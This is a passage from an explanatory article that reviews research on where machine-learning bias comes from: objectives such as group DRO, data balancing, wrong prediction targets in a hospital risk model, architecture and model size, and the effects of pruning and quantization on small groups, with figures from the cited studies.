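Under the usual settings, the new objective made no difference to the celebrity photos and almost none to the sentence pairs. The networks were large enough to memorize their training examples, and even the worst group's training accuracy was at least 99%. When every group's training loss is close to zero, the average and the maximum are too, so there is nothing left for either objective to improve. The networks still did badly on new examples from the small groups because a network can memorize 56 birds without learning to recognize others.

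Strong regularization prevents a network from memorizing every training example, so it gets some wrong, and the objective determines which ones. On Waterbirds with a strong penalty, training accuracy on the worst group fell to 35.7% when the network was trained on average loss, but was 97.5% with group DRO.

On the celebrity photos, the two changes improved worst-group accuracy only in combination. Switching to group DRO alone left it unchanged, and strengthening the penalty alone lowered it by 3.3 points. Making both changes raised it by 45.6 points, while average accuracy fell only from 94.8% to 93.5%.

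The loss on a small group can still be higher on new examples than in training. Sagawa and colleagues allowed for this by adding C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a constant the developer tunes. This gives small groups more weight in training, and worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 84.6% to 90.5%.

### Is a worst-group objective the same as different data?

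*Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias* (Słowik and Bottou, 2021) proves that group DRO is closely related to ordinary training on a different mix of the same groups. So although group DRO leaves the dataset unchanged, it supports the algorithm side of the PULSE argument less clearly than it seems to.

The reasoning is roughly as follows. Suppose that at some setting w* of the parameters, no small change would reduce the worst group's loss. If several groups are tied for worst, no small step can help all of them at once, which is possible only if their slopes cancel out when combined with suitable weights:

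λ₁∇L₁(w*) + … + λ_K∇L_K(w*) = 0

Here ∇ is the slope with respect to all the parameters. The weights are never negative and sum to one, so the left-hand side is also the slope of the average loss on a dataset in which group k has share λ_k. The average loss on that reweighted dataset therefore has zero slope at the worst-group solution.

The theorem requires each group's loss to have a well-defined slope at w*. If the loss is convex, meaning bowl-shaped, every level point is a minimum, and training on the reweighted data can reach the same model, as it did in the two-group example. The losses of neural networks are not convex, so a level point can be the top of a hill. Sagawa and colleagues constructed a case with two data points in which group DRO achieves a worst loss of 0.6, while every weighting gives a model with a worst loss of 1.

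Słowik and Bottou doubt that this matters much in practice. Large networks tend to train in regions where the loss hardly curves downward in any direction. The efficient algorithms for group DRO also work by adjusting group weights, so they would miss such a solution too.

There is also a result in the other direction. Take any model that minimizes the average loss on some mix of groups, and record each group's loss under it as r_g. The same model then minimizes a worst-group objective with those constants subtracted:

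the maximum over groups g of [L_g(w) − r_g]

At the trained model, every bracket is zero. A nearby model could do better only by making all of them negative. That would also lower the average loss, which is impossible because the average is already at its minimum.

Ordinary training therefore amounts to a worst-group objective that allows each group a certain loss. In the two-group example, training on the 90/10 data is equivalent to allowing the small group a loss of 0.81 and the large group 0.01. Few developers would set those numbers as a goal. Słowik and Bottou argue that making these allowances explicit separates the mathematics from the decision about which results are acceptable.

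Setting all the constants to zero, as plain group DRO does, is not always fair. If one group's photos come from bad cameras, its loss will stay high whatever the model does, and training will make the model worse for everyone else in exchange for tiny improvements on that group. Słowik and Bottou recommend first training a separate model for each group to see how well the chosen kind of model can do. If the result for a group is unacceptable, neither group DRO nor reweighting will fix it, and the developer needs better data or a different model. If it is acceptable, the loss that model reaches can serve as the group's constant.

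### Throwing most of the data away

Even when suitable weights provably exist, finding them can be as hard as solving the worst-group problem itself, as Sagawa and colleagues point out. Developers usually give every group the same total weight instead, which is close to LeCun's recommendation to show the network every category equally often.

In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) compared this shortcut with group DRO on the same three datasets and a fourth, of online comments labeled for toxicity. They balanced the groups either by sampling rare examples more often or by discarding examples at random until every group was the same size as the smallest.

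| Worst-group accuracy | Celebrity photos | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | Comments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 79.7% | 85.5% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 73.5% |
| Rare groups sampled more often | 84.3% | 87.6% | 69.6% | 72.0% | 78.4% |
| Large groups cut down | 85.6% | 89.1% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 78.8% |
| Group DRO | 86.9% | 87.1% | 78.0% | 69.9% | 80.5% |

Cutting the celebrity photos down to four groups of 1,387 each keeps only about 3.4% of the original images, yet the model did better on its worst group than when it was trained on all of them. Group DRO leads on average only because of its results on MultiNLI. Idrissi and colleagues suspect that balancing is too crude for that dataset, because few of the sentence pairs contain a negation. Discarding most of the data removes a mild false cue, but also much of what the model needed to learn.

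The two ways of balancing behave differently when a network can memorize its training set. Extra weight on an example has little effect once its loss is near zero, whereas removing an example eliminates its influence on the model. When Idrissi and colleagues allowed only weak regularization, average worst-group accuracy fell by 12 points with reweighted sampling and 10.3 with group DRO, but by only 1.5 with the smaller dataset.

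The most surprising row is for standard training, which reached 79.7% worst-group accuracy on the celebrity photos. Sagawa and colleagues reported 41.1% under the usual settings, with the same data and the same average loss. Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 combinations of settings such as the learning rate and the penalty, and kept the version that did best for the worst group on a separate set of labeled examples. When they chose by average accuracy instead, the methods lost between 10 and 24 points of worst-group accuracy. Much of the apparent effect of an objective may therefore come from the measure developers use to choose between finished models.

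These comparisons support LeCun's view that balancing categories is an efficient remedy, at least where one strong false cue dominates the data. But group DRO does about as well without changing the dataset, so the comparisons do not show that the imbalance was the only cause. They used ResNet50 and BERT, which are small by current standards, and balancing and group DRO may not perform as similarly on much larger models.

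### Predicting the wrong thing

All of these methods assume that the label is what the developer wants to know. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) describes a commercial system for which this was false. American hospitals used it to find patients with complex health needs, who then got extra help such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The system did not use race as an input. It predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the following year and treated a high cost as a sign of great need.

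Obermeyer and colleagues compared the algorithm's scores with the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large hospital. At the score that triggered automatic selection for the program, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. The cost predictions were about equally accurate for both groups. But hospitals and insurers spent $1,801 less per year on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of conditions, probably in part because Black patients had poorer access to care and less trust in doctors. A model that predicts cost correctly will therefore underestimate how ill Black patients are.

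A worst-group objective would probably have done little about this. If the loss measures errors in predicted cost, and those errors are similar for both groups, neither group has a much higher loss for the objective to reduce.

To test the target's effect directly, the team trained three new models on the same patients, with the same inputs and procedure, changing only what the models predicted.

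| What the model predicts | Black share of the top 3% by score | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the target nearly doubled the Black share of the highest-risk group. The study's best-known figure, a rise from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes instead from a simulation in which the team replaced healthier white patients with sicker Black ones until the two groups were equally ill at the cutoff.

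The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the team had the model predict a combination of health and cost, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758.

Researchers disagree about which component was at fault. Obermeyer and colleagues describe their remedy as a change to the data, specifically the labels, and say the fitting procedure can stay the same. *Auditing fairness in clinical AI systems using provenance-based simulation* also cites the case as evidence that training data can be a source of bias, but *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* classifies it under model definition and design.

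This case is hard to classify because the label is part of both the data and the objective. The label is a column in the dataset, but the loss function also compares predictions with it, so replacing cost with illness as the label changes the quantity that training minimizes.

It still seems more accurate to call this a fault in the objective. The cost records were accurate, and more of them would have improved only the prediction of cost, which was the wrong target. The hospital already had records of illness, so the developer could have chosen to predict illness instead. If nobody had recorded illness, the fault would have been much harder to fix without collecting new data.

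*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that additional information can make a model with the wrong target worse. Courts want to know who will commit another offense, but the records only show who was arrested. If two people have the same number of past arrests and one lives in a more heavily policed neighborhood, that person probably committed fewer offenses and so is less likely to offend again, but is more likely to be arrested. A model given the neighborhood will therefore predict arrests better but can predict crime worse. In the paper's simulation, this happened when neighborhood had little effect on whether people committed crimes.

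Developers can sometimes compare possible targets before they build the full system. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a tool for this called AEquity. Its developers tested it on the hospital data with total cost, avoidable cost and chronic conditions as possible targets. They report that a sample of 1,024 patients, 3% of those available, was enough to identify the least biased target. The tool can only compare outcomes that someone has already measured.

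## Do architecture and size matter when the data are balanced?

In most of the experiments so far, some group was rare or some cue was misleading, so the unwanted behavior could still be blamed on the data. A stricter test gives every group the same number of examples and the same mix of labels, then checks whether the model still does worse on one group than it needs to. Balanced data are also useful for checking LeCun's view that the choice between standard architectures does not favor any type of person.

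### Training groups apart and together

Some groups may simply be harder than others. If one group's photos are darker, a model will probably do worse on them however it is trained. Bell and Sagun (2022), in *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, separate this difficulty from whatever shared training adds to it. They first train one model on each group alone and subtract the two accuracies on new examples. They call this the estimated disparity:

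d̃ = accuracy on A (trained on A) − accuracy on B (trained on B)

Then they train a single model of the same kind on both groups and subtract again, which gives the observed disparity:

d = accuracy on A (trained on A and B) − accuracy on B (trained on A and B)

The amplification factor is k = d/d̃, where d is the gap between groups under the shared model and d̃ is the gap under separate models. Suppose the separate models get 90% and 80%, and the shared model gets 89% and 77%. The gap has grown from 10 points to 12, so k is 1.2. Bias amplification is zero by definition if the labels have no link to the groups, but k can still show a problem in such data.

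In a controlled test, Bell and Sagun used CIFAR-100, a collection of tiny photos of animals and everyday things. ResNet-18, an image network with 18 layers, easily tells flowers from aquatic mammals but has trouble telling medium-sized mammals from carnivores. Bell and Sagun merged the two tasks into one by giving flowers and medium-sized mammals one label and aquatic mammals and carnivores the other. The easy pair of classes formed one group and the hard pair formed the other. The groups were the same size and each label was equally common in both, so knowing an image's group didn't help in guessing its label.

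The network trained on both groups learned the easy group much sooner. It eventually got every training image right in both groups, but it did worse on new images from the hard group than a network trained on that group alone. The shared network had seen twice as many images, so a shortage of data does not explain its worse performance.

### Why the harder group loses out

Training adjusts a network in small steps that each reduce the average loss, and networks trained this way tend to learn simple patterns before complicated ones. For example, a network might be trained to tell circles from triangles on a page where a straight line separates them in the top half and a curve separates them in the bottom half. If it is trained only on the bottom half, it has to learn the curve. If it is trained on the whole page, learning a straight line quickly removes most of the loss, and nearly all the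 remaining errors are in the bottom half. A large network can then remove those errors by memorizing the examples, which does not help it with new ones.

How hard two classes are to tell apart depends partly on the model as well as the data. Bell and Sagun ranked pairs of classes by how well several different models could distinguish them. The rankings always agreed to some extent, but only weakly for some pairs of models. The distance between the average images of two classes, which is measured from the images alone, explained only about 6% of the variation in ResNet-18's accuracy. A developer therefore can't reliably find the hard group by inspecting the dataset, and has to train the model and test it.

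### Which design choices widen the gap

Bell and Sagun repeated the experiment with 30 random combinations of easy and hard pairs. They found that k was 1.19 ± 0.12 for ResNet-18 and 0.84 ± 0.04 for LeNet, a much simpler network that LeCun and colleagues published in 1998. On the same images, an expected gap of ten points became about twelve with ResNet-18 and about eight with LeNet.

This is a weak argument for using LeNet, because the simpler models all had poor accuracy overall. Bell and Sagun suggest that these models may have learned too little to do well on any group.

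Other experiments kept the ResNet-18 design and changed one setting. Making the network wider, with more channels in each layer, reduced k almost to 1. During training, k rose to about 1.2 early on and then settled slightly above 1, which supports Hooker's warning about stopping early. Weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, made almost no difference. Bell and Sagun had expected it to push the network toward simpler patterns and widen the gap.

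The most effective change was a gradient penalty, which adds this term to the loss:

λ(‖∇ₓf(x)‖ − C)²

Here ‖∇ₓf(x)‖ is how sharply the network's output changes when its input x changes slightly, C is the steepness the developer wants, and λ sets the penalty's strength. The penalty brought k below 1 at every value of C they tried. They read this as support for their explanation, since a high C favors complicated patterns. But by that explanation, a low C should have made the gap worse because it favors simple patterns, so the penalty may work for some other reason.

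### Balanced photos of faces and homes

Bell and Sagun also tested real photos of people from FairFace. They gave each racial category the same number of faces and the same age distribution, then trained ResNet-18 to sort the faces into nine age ranges. The network did worst on faces that annotators had marked as Black. In all but one comparison with another category, the gap was larger than predicted from the separately trained models. Joint training had the opposite effect for faces marked as white, where the gaps were always smaller than predicted.

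Their other case was Dollar Street, a set of photos of household objects from homes with very different incomes. After they equalized the number of photos from each quarter of the income range, the gaps between the poorest homes and the rest were again larger than predicted. This evidence is weaker because there were too few photos to match the mix of objects across incomes, and because the classifier used features from a network trained on another dataset, which may have had its own imbalance.

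Bell and Sagun then tried to shrink the gap for Black faces. They put back the photos of Black people that they had removed to balance the set, which gave this group about 1.6 times as many photos as each of the others. This narrowed the gap with every other group. Showing each Black face twice as often in the balanced set also helped, but less.

The cause and the fix can therefore lie in different components. Part of this gap arose from how the network learned when the groups shared it, even though each group had the same number of photos. Yet the best remedy tested was more data. A developer who only equalized the number of photos per group, as LeCun's preferred fix would suggest, would still have had the gap.

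### When should sharing a model hurt?

Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, derived mathematically when shared training should widen a gap. Each example has d features, drawn from a normal distribution. Its label is a weighted sum of the features plus random noise, and the weights, the noise and the spread of the features can all differ between two groups. The model is linear, with m adjustable parameters that act on random mixtures of the features, and training minimizes squared error plus a penalty on large parameters. Their formulas apply when m, d and the number of examples n are all very large.

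A version with one feature shows how a gap can appear between groups of equal size. Suppose the correct weight is 1 for group A and 0 for group B, there is no noise, and the feature has a variance of 2 in group A and 1 in group B. A single shared weight w then has an average loss of

½ × 2(w − 1)² + ½ × w²

The slope is 3w − 2, which is zero at w = 2/3. Group A's loss is then 2 × (1/3)², or 0.22, and group B's is (2/3)², or 0.44. A separate model for each group would fit perfectly. Group B's loss is twice as high because group A's feature varies more. The same error in the weight adds more to A's loss than to B's, so the shared weight ends up closer to the one that fits A.

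The full theory's main prediction is that a model can widen the gap between groups even when they are equally large and the data contain no false cue. The effect of model size depends on how the number of features compares with the number of examples. If there are more features than examples, amplification peaks when the model has about as many parameters as there are examples, and larger models still amplify the gap. If there are clearly fewer features than examples, the shared model's gap shrinks as the model grows and then levels off. If the numbers of features and examples are close, large models can amplify the gap greatly.

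The theory is less accurate about training time. It predicts almost no amplification early in training and, for models with more parameters than examples, increasing amplification later. Bell and Sagun measured a peak early in training, followed by a decline. Their measurement is more reliable for image networks, because the theory covers only linear models and treats longer training as equivalent to a weaker penalty.

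Sharing a model can also help the harder group. Subramonian and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits colored red or green at random, after giving wrong labels to 5% of the red digits and 25% of the green ones. When they trained a separate network for each color, performance was much worse on green digits. A shared network did about equally well on both, because the same rule applies to both colors and the network could learn it largely from the cleaner red examples. Shared training may therefore help a group with noisy labels but hurt one that needs its own rule.

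### When a larger network relies on a false cue

Width helped in the balanced CIFAR-100 experiment, but it can do harm when the data contain a false cue. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) studied this with the celebrity photos and Waterbirds in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*. An overparameterized model has more than enough parameters to fit every training example. They varied the model's size while giving each group the same total weight in the loss, a simpler remedy than group DRO.

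On the celebrity photos, the narrowest network got 25.6% of new examples wrong in its worst group. Networks wide enough to fit all the training photos got more than 60% wrong in theirs. On Waterbirds, the best small model had a worst-group error of 26.6%, and the best overparameterized one had 42.4%. Average error fell as the models grew, so a developer who watched only the average would have chosen a large model. Without the extra weight on small groups, models of every size did badly on their worst group.

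Sagawa and colleagues explain this by counting how many examples a model has to memorize. One of their simulations used 3,000 examples, each with 100 genuine but noisy clues to the label and 100 much clearer signs of a false cue, which matched the label in 90% of the examples. A model could fit the training data perfectly using either set, as long as it memorized the examples that set got wrong. If it relied on the false cue, it would have to memorize the 300 exceptions. If it used the genuine clues as well as possible, it would still be wrong about 16% of the time because of the noise, and would have to memorize roughly 480 examples.

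Training favors the model that memorizes less because, among the linear models that fit the data, it tends toward the one with the smallest parameters. Memorizing an example requires additional weight on features unique to it, so the total weight grows with the number of examples memorized. This total depends on the number of exceptions for a model that uses the false cue, and on the size of the whole dataset for one that uses the genuine clues. A small model can't memorize the exceptions, so relying on the false cue leads to a high loss if the exceptions count extra in the loss.

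The calculation also explains when size stops being harmful. If the false cue matches the label only half the time, using it would mean memorizing 1,500 examples, so relying on the genuine clues takes less memorization. In simulations of this case, large models did better on their worst group than any small one. The same happened when the false cue was noisy enough. Bell and Sagun's data had no false cue, which fits their finding that wider networks had smaller gaps.

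Removing examples from the large groups works for the same reason. When Sagawa and colleagues cut all the groups of celebrity photos to the same size, a large network had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the small network trained on all the photos. Average error was about 11% for both. A larger network increased worst-group error with one version of the dataset and reduced it with another, so the effect of size depended on the data.

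Relying on a false cue can even improve a model's accuracy on ordinary test data. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves, for linear regression, a trade-off between avoiding a false cue and keeping the loss low on test data that resemble the training data.

### Models that are too small can amplify more

The harm from a false cue does not simply increase with model size. Hall and colleagues made two artificial groups by inverting the colors of some CIFAR-100 images, like a photographic negative. They gave each image one of two labels and inverted images with one label more often, so that inversion was a partial clue to the label. The two groups were still about the same size. When inversion was equally common under both labels, the models did not amplify bias, whatever else the researchers did. When the link between inversion and label was of intermediate strength,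 the models exaggerated it.

Hall and colleagues varied the network's depth from 8 layers to 110, its width from 4 channels to 64, and its weight decay over a thousandfold range. In each case, amplification was lowest at a middle capacity and rose on both sides. They suggest that a network with little capacity relies on whatever is easiest to detect, which here was inversion. A network with a lot of capacity, they suggest, can detect both the object and the inversion, and it uses the inversion to become more confident.

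Accuracy kept rising with depth and width over the same range, so the most accurate network did not have the lowest amplification. Accuracy was highest with a weight decay of 0.00019, and amplification was lowest with a weight decay of 0.00052.

The amount of training data also had an uneven effect. Amplification fell when the training set was large, presumably because the networks could learn the true pattern more precisely. It also fell when the training set was very small, and Hall and colleagues think this was because the networks fitted chance patterns in the sample and never learned the link between inversion and label well enough to exaggerate it. Less amplification can therefore be a sign of a worse model, as it may have been with LeNet.

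Throughout, the result depended on whether the group was easier to recognize than the label. When the researchers swapped the two, so that the network had to detect inversion and the object served as the group, the network weakened the link early in training. In another experiment, they blended an image showing the class with one showing the group and varied how visible each was. Amplification became positive only when the group's image was more visible. This makes it hard to identify a single safe network size, because the result depends on how easy the group is to recognize compared with the label, which the developer may never have measured.

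### Searching for a fairer architecture

If architecture affects disparities, a developer could look for an architecture that keeps them small. In *Rethinking Bias Mitigation*, Dooley, Dickerson and colleagues (2022) did this for face identification, in which a system finds the face in a gallery that is most similar to the one in a photo. They balanced two face datasets by gender, then trained 29 existing architectures on them in 355 runs.

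Their main measure was rank disparity. For each photo, they counted how many images of other people the system ranked closer than an image of the right person. They averaged these counts for men and for women and took the difference, so zero means the system works equally well for both on average. The most accurate model was often not the fairest, because among models with an error below 30%, the correlation between error and rank disparity was only 0.11 on the celebrity photos (CelebA) and 0.29 on the other dataset, VGGFace2.

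Dooley and colleagues then ran an automatic search over 729 versions of the basic building block of Dual Path Networks (DPN), a design that had done well on both datasets. The search program trained candidates and used the results to choose what to try next, aiming for both low error and low disparity. The results below include ReXNet and Swin, two other existing architectures, and ArcFace, a standard face-recognition method.

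| Training photos | Model | Error | Rank disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGGFace2 | Found by the search | 3.66% | 0.23 |
| VGGFace2 | DPN | 3.56% | 0.27 |
| VGGFace2 | ReXNet | 4.09% | 0.27 |
| VGGFace2 | Swin | 5.47% | 0.38 |
| CelebA | Best found by the search | 3.22% | 1.96 |
| CelebA | ArcFace | 11.30% | 4.60 |

On VGGFace2, the design found by the search was only slightly fairer than the one it started from, and a little less accurate. The difference on CelebA looks much larger, but the gain in accuracy would be modest if ArcFace's error on that dataset is 4.35%, as the paper reports elsewhere.

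The new models also had smaller disparities than existing ones on datasets labeled by race and age, although the search had used only gender. One possible reason is that they retained less information about gender. A simple classifier could infer gender from the last layer of the new VGGFace2 model with 70% accuracy, compared with 86% to 91% for versions of DPN.

The experiment can't establish Dooley and colleagues' conclusion that biases are inherent in architectures. Their search also varied the loss function, the optimizer (the rule for adjusting parameters) and the learning rate, so some of the improvement may have come from the objective or the training procedure. Their comparison of existing architectures varied these settings too, although in similar ways for every architecture. The results still count against LeCun's view that standard architectures are neutral, because the disparities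 differed widely on the same gender-balanced photos.

The effect of changing the data also varied unpredictably with the model. One known remedy is to deliberately mislabel some training examples from the group the model performs better on. This cut the rank disparity from 2.18 to 0.03 in one of the new CelebA models, but raised the error from 3.25% to 5.20%. In the other two, it more than doubled the disparity and raised the error to about 12%.

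### Do larger language models have stronger stereotypes?

Language models are much harder to test this way. Their training text contains trillions of words, and nobody can label and balance all of it by social group. Researchers have mostly compared finished models of different sizes instead.

In the influential paper *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. They gave each model the same message in African American English and in standard American English, without mentioning race, and measured how likely the model was to continue "a person who says this tends to be" with words such as "intelligent" or "lazy". They also asked the models directly about African Americans.

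The published version, *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, reports that larger models understood the dialect better and expressed less open prejudice, but had more negative associations with people who used it. These associations also affected decisions. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was something the defendant had said, the models convicted in 68.7% of cases when the defendant used the dialect and 62.1% when the defendant did not.

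The comparison by size is weaker than the evidence that the prejudice exists, because it grouped models from different families into four size classes, and the largest class contained only one model. Hofmann and colleagues trace the prejudice to the web pages used for training. They argue that developers filter out open racism and train models to avoid it, but do nothing comparable about dialect prejudice. On this account, size affects how much of the prejudice a model picks up from the data.

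Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit vs. Implicit*, found the same divergence in versions of Meta's Llama models that had not been further trained to answer users. To measure implicit bias, they asked each model to match names or other words for two groups with a pair of attributes, such as "career" and "family". To measure explicit bias, they asked whether it agreed with a direct statement of the stereotype. As the models grew from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, explicit bias fell to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, while implicit bias rose to about 0.72.

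These models differed in training data as well as size. The Llama 2 models were trained on 2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), the smallest models on 9 trillion, and the Llama 3 and 3.1 models on 15 trillion. On the implicit test, a model that picked two words at random from the list of ten would match the stereotype about 28% of the time, so a weak model may score low because it can't do the task. Part of the rise may therefore just reflect improving ability.

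More recent work casts doubt on a general effect of size. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) calculated correlations between model size and gender, racial and religious bias on five benchmarks, using models from several families. Larger models were significantly more biased in 9 of the 15 combinations when the test had models compare groups, but in only one when it presented groups in isolation.

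The same paper compares models of similar size that were told to answer at random, so that any consistent preference would reveal a bias. On StereoSet, a benchmark of stereotypes, the bias score was 34.7% for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters and 32.4% for Qwen3 with 30 billion. It was −1.6% for Qwen3.5 with 27 billion and −5.2% for Qwen3.6 with 35 billion. Something other than total size must account for most of that drop. The developers may have changed the data, the architecture or the later training, and the scores don't show which of these caused it.

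*Melange* (2026) found that the effect of size on bias differs between families of models that process both images and text. Within a family, the strongest kinds of bias were much the same at every size, which the paper attributes to the image-processing component and to the training that shapes a model's answers.

*Effects of Model Scale and Quantization on Social Bias and Abstention* (Paxton, Wuraola and Thakker, 2026) compared models of different sizes within three families. It used BBQ, a set of 58,492 questions about social groups, many of which don't give enough information for an answer. A typical question describes a man and a woman at an engineering event and asks who the engineer is. The right answer is "unknown" unless the text identifies the engineer. Accuracy rose steadily with model size (from 49% to 89% in the Qwen3 family, for example), but bias showed no simple trend.

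A low bias score on this test can mean that a model has stopped relying on stereotypes or that it answers "unknown" too often, even when the text identifies the engineer. When Paxton and colleagues removed the "unknown" option, the models showed preferences for one group or the other in cases where they had previously answered "unknown". Comparing sizes within a model family removes some of the differences between developers, but models in the same family may still differ in their data or later training. None of these comparisons isolates size, which would require training several sizes of the same architecture on the same text with the same procedure.

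## What do compression and privacy training do to small groups?

Compression allows a cleaner test than model size does, because a developer can compress one finished model and compare the result with the original.

Quantization stores each weight (parameter) with fewer bits. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values, a 4-bit number 16 and a 3-bit number only eight, so quantization rounds each weight to one of a few levels. Ferrara (2026) points out in *QuantiBias* that this does not change the training data, objective or prompt. If a finished model's answers change, the rounding changed them. Some quantization methods use sample text to decide which weights to round most carefully, so a little data can still affect the result.

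Pruning sets weights to zero, usually those already closest to zero. Developers often prune gradually during training so that the remaining weights can compensate. This changes the training procedure, though not the data or the loss function, so pruning is a less clean test than quantization.

### Pruning a hair-color classifier

In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) trained networks to recognize blond hair in the celebrity photos, using 30 networks at each level of compression so that the result would not depend on chance in a single training run. Average accuracy was 94.73% without pruning, 94.07% with 90% of the weights removed and 93.39% with 95% removed. Quantizing to 8 bits lowered it by less than 0.1 percentage points.

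They argue that these small losses hide much larger ones for underrepresented groups, a result that Hooker's 2021 essay relies on. Their main example is the false positive rate, the share of people without blond hair whom the network labels blond. At 95% pruning, it rose by a relative 49.54% for men and 6.32% for women, but the men's rate started very low. The increases look less dramatic when all the published ones are applied to the starting rates.

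| Error rate | Men, unpruned | Men, 95% pruned | Women, unpruned | Women, 95% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positives | 0.93% | 1.39% | 4.12% | 4.38% |
| False negatives | 62.65% | 67.92% | 19.09% | 26.78% |
| All errors | 2.37% | 2.95% | 7.15% | 8.91% |

The men's false positive rate rose by less than half a percentage point. False negatives, where the network misses blond hair, rose more for women in both relative and absolute terms. Total error rose by about a quarter for men and women alike.

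Blond men are much rarer than blond women in the training photos, so false negatives matter most for judging the effect on small groups. The unpruned networks already missed 63% of blond men. After pruning, they lost 14% of their correct identifications of blond men, but only 10% of those of blond women. Pruning therefore hurt the smaller group more when measured by lost correct identifications, but less when measured by added errors.

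The evidence is clearer for age. Total error rose from 5.17% to 6.24% for young people and from 5.73% to 7.78% for older people, who are a minority in the photos. Among men, the relative increase was 8% for the young and 49% for the older group. The paper's figures for young women can't be used because they are identical to its figures for all young people. That must be a mistake, since the error for young men is much lower.

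Hooker and colleagues also looked for photos whose most common predicted label differed between the pruned and unpruned networks. Rare attributes were overrepresented in these photos, and even the unpruned networks got only about half of them right. A developer can find such photos without group labels, then have people inspect them.

### Why a small group can be more sensitive

Tran, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy*, offer a mathematical explanation. They measure the damage to group a as R(a), the increase in its average loss when pruning moves the weights from θ to θ′. This damage has an upper limit:

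R(a) ≤ ‖g_a‖ × ‖θ′ − θ‖ + ½λ_a × ‖θ′ − θ‖² + smaller terms

g_a is the slope of the group's loss at the trained weights, λ_a is its greatest curvature, and ‖θ′ − θ‖ is how far the weights moved. That distance is the same for every group, so the limit can differ between groups only if their slopes or curvatures differ.

Small groups tend to have steep slopes because training stops where the average loss is level, even if each group's own loss still slopes. If group A makes up 90% of the data and group B 10%, their slopes at that point satisfy 0.9g_A + 0.1g_B = 0, so B's slope is nine times as steep as A's and has the opposite sign. In the two-group example from the start, training ended at w = 0.1, where the slopes are 0.2 for A and −1.8 for B. Pruning that weight to zero lowers A's loss from 0.01 to 0 and raises B's from 0.81 to 1.

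Rounding the weight up to 0.2 would have had the opposite effect, raising A's loss to 0.04 and lowering B's to 0.64. The formula therefore shows how sensitive a group is to compression, but not whether compression will hurt it. With more than two groups, the slopes only have to cancel out overall, so the smallest group doesn't necessarily have the steepest slope.

Curvature tends to be larger for groups the model is unsure about. When a model chooses between two labels and gives one probability f, part of the curvature is proportional to f(1 − f), which is largest at f = 0.5. When f is near 0.5, a small change in the weights can easily change the predicted label.

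Tran and colleagues tested this on a network that sorts faces into five ethnic categories. White people made up 42% of the photos and a category called "Others" 7%. As pruning increased, accuracy stayed level or rose for white faces and fell sharply for "Others". But the groups in this test were also the labels, so a network damaged by pruning would produce the same pattern if it guessed "white" more often. When the team compared age groups instead, with the network still predicting ethnicity, the gap between the best and worst groups shrank from 17.9 points at 30% pruning to 13.4 at 90%.

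The proposed remedy is to retrain the pruned network with a penalty for unequal losses across groups. In the age test, this cut the gap at 90% pruning to 5 points, but overall accuracy fell from 55.9% to 47.2%.

### Rounding a language model

Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, quantized three small chat models to between 8 and 3 bits and tested them on 12,148 BBQ questions whose correct answer is "unknown". Each model answered every question five times at each precision. A question counted as unbiased if the original model never chose the stereotyped person. An unbiased question counted as newly biased if the quantized model chose that person at least once.

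| Model | Newly biased, 8 bits | 6 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | Rise in perplexity, 4 bits | 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.5% | 1.3% | 3.4% | 21.1% | 10.5% | 83.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.9% | 0.9% | 5.6% | 17.7% | 2.8% | 10.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.1% | 0.3% | 2.2% | 6.0% | 4.0% | 27.5% |

On most of the questions that changed, the models gave stereotyped answers far more often than the low threshold of one in five. The paper's averages imply that at 3 bits the models chose the stereotype about nine times out of ten on those questions.

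Developers often check a compressed model by measuring its perplexity, or how badly it predicts ordinary text. According to the paper's abstract, this check would miss the new bias because perplexity rose by less than 3% at 4 bits in all three models. But the paper's table lists 4-bit increases of 4.0% for Qwen and 10.5% for Phi. At 3 bits, Phi's perplexity rose by 83%, which few developers would overlook. The argument is strongest for Mistral, which had the smallest rise in perplexity at both precisions but almost as many newly biased questions as Phi.

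Tracking only the questions that originally had no stereotyped answers also exaggerates the harm, because answers to those questions can only become more stereotyped. On questions where the original models had always chosen the stereotype, the 3-bit models chose it about 71% of the time. There were far fewer of these questions, though, and the overall share of stereotyped answers still rose from 17.5% to 24.2%.

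### Why other studies found less

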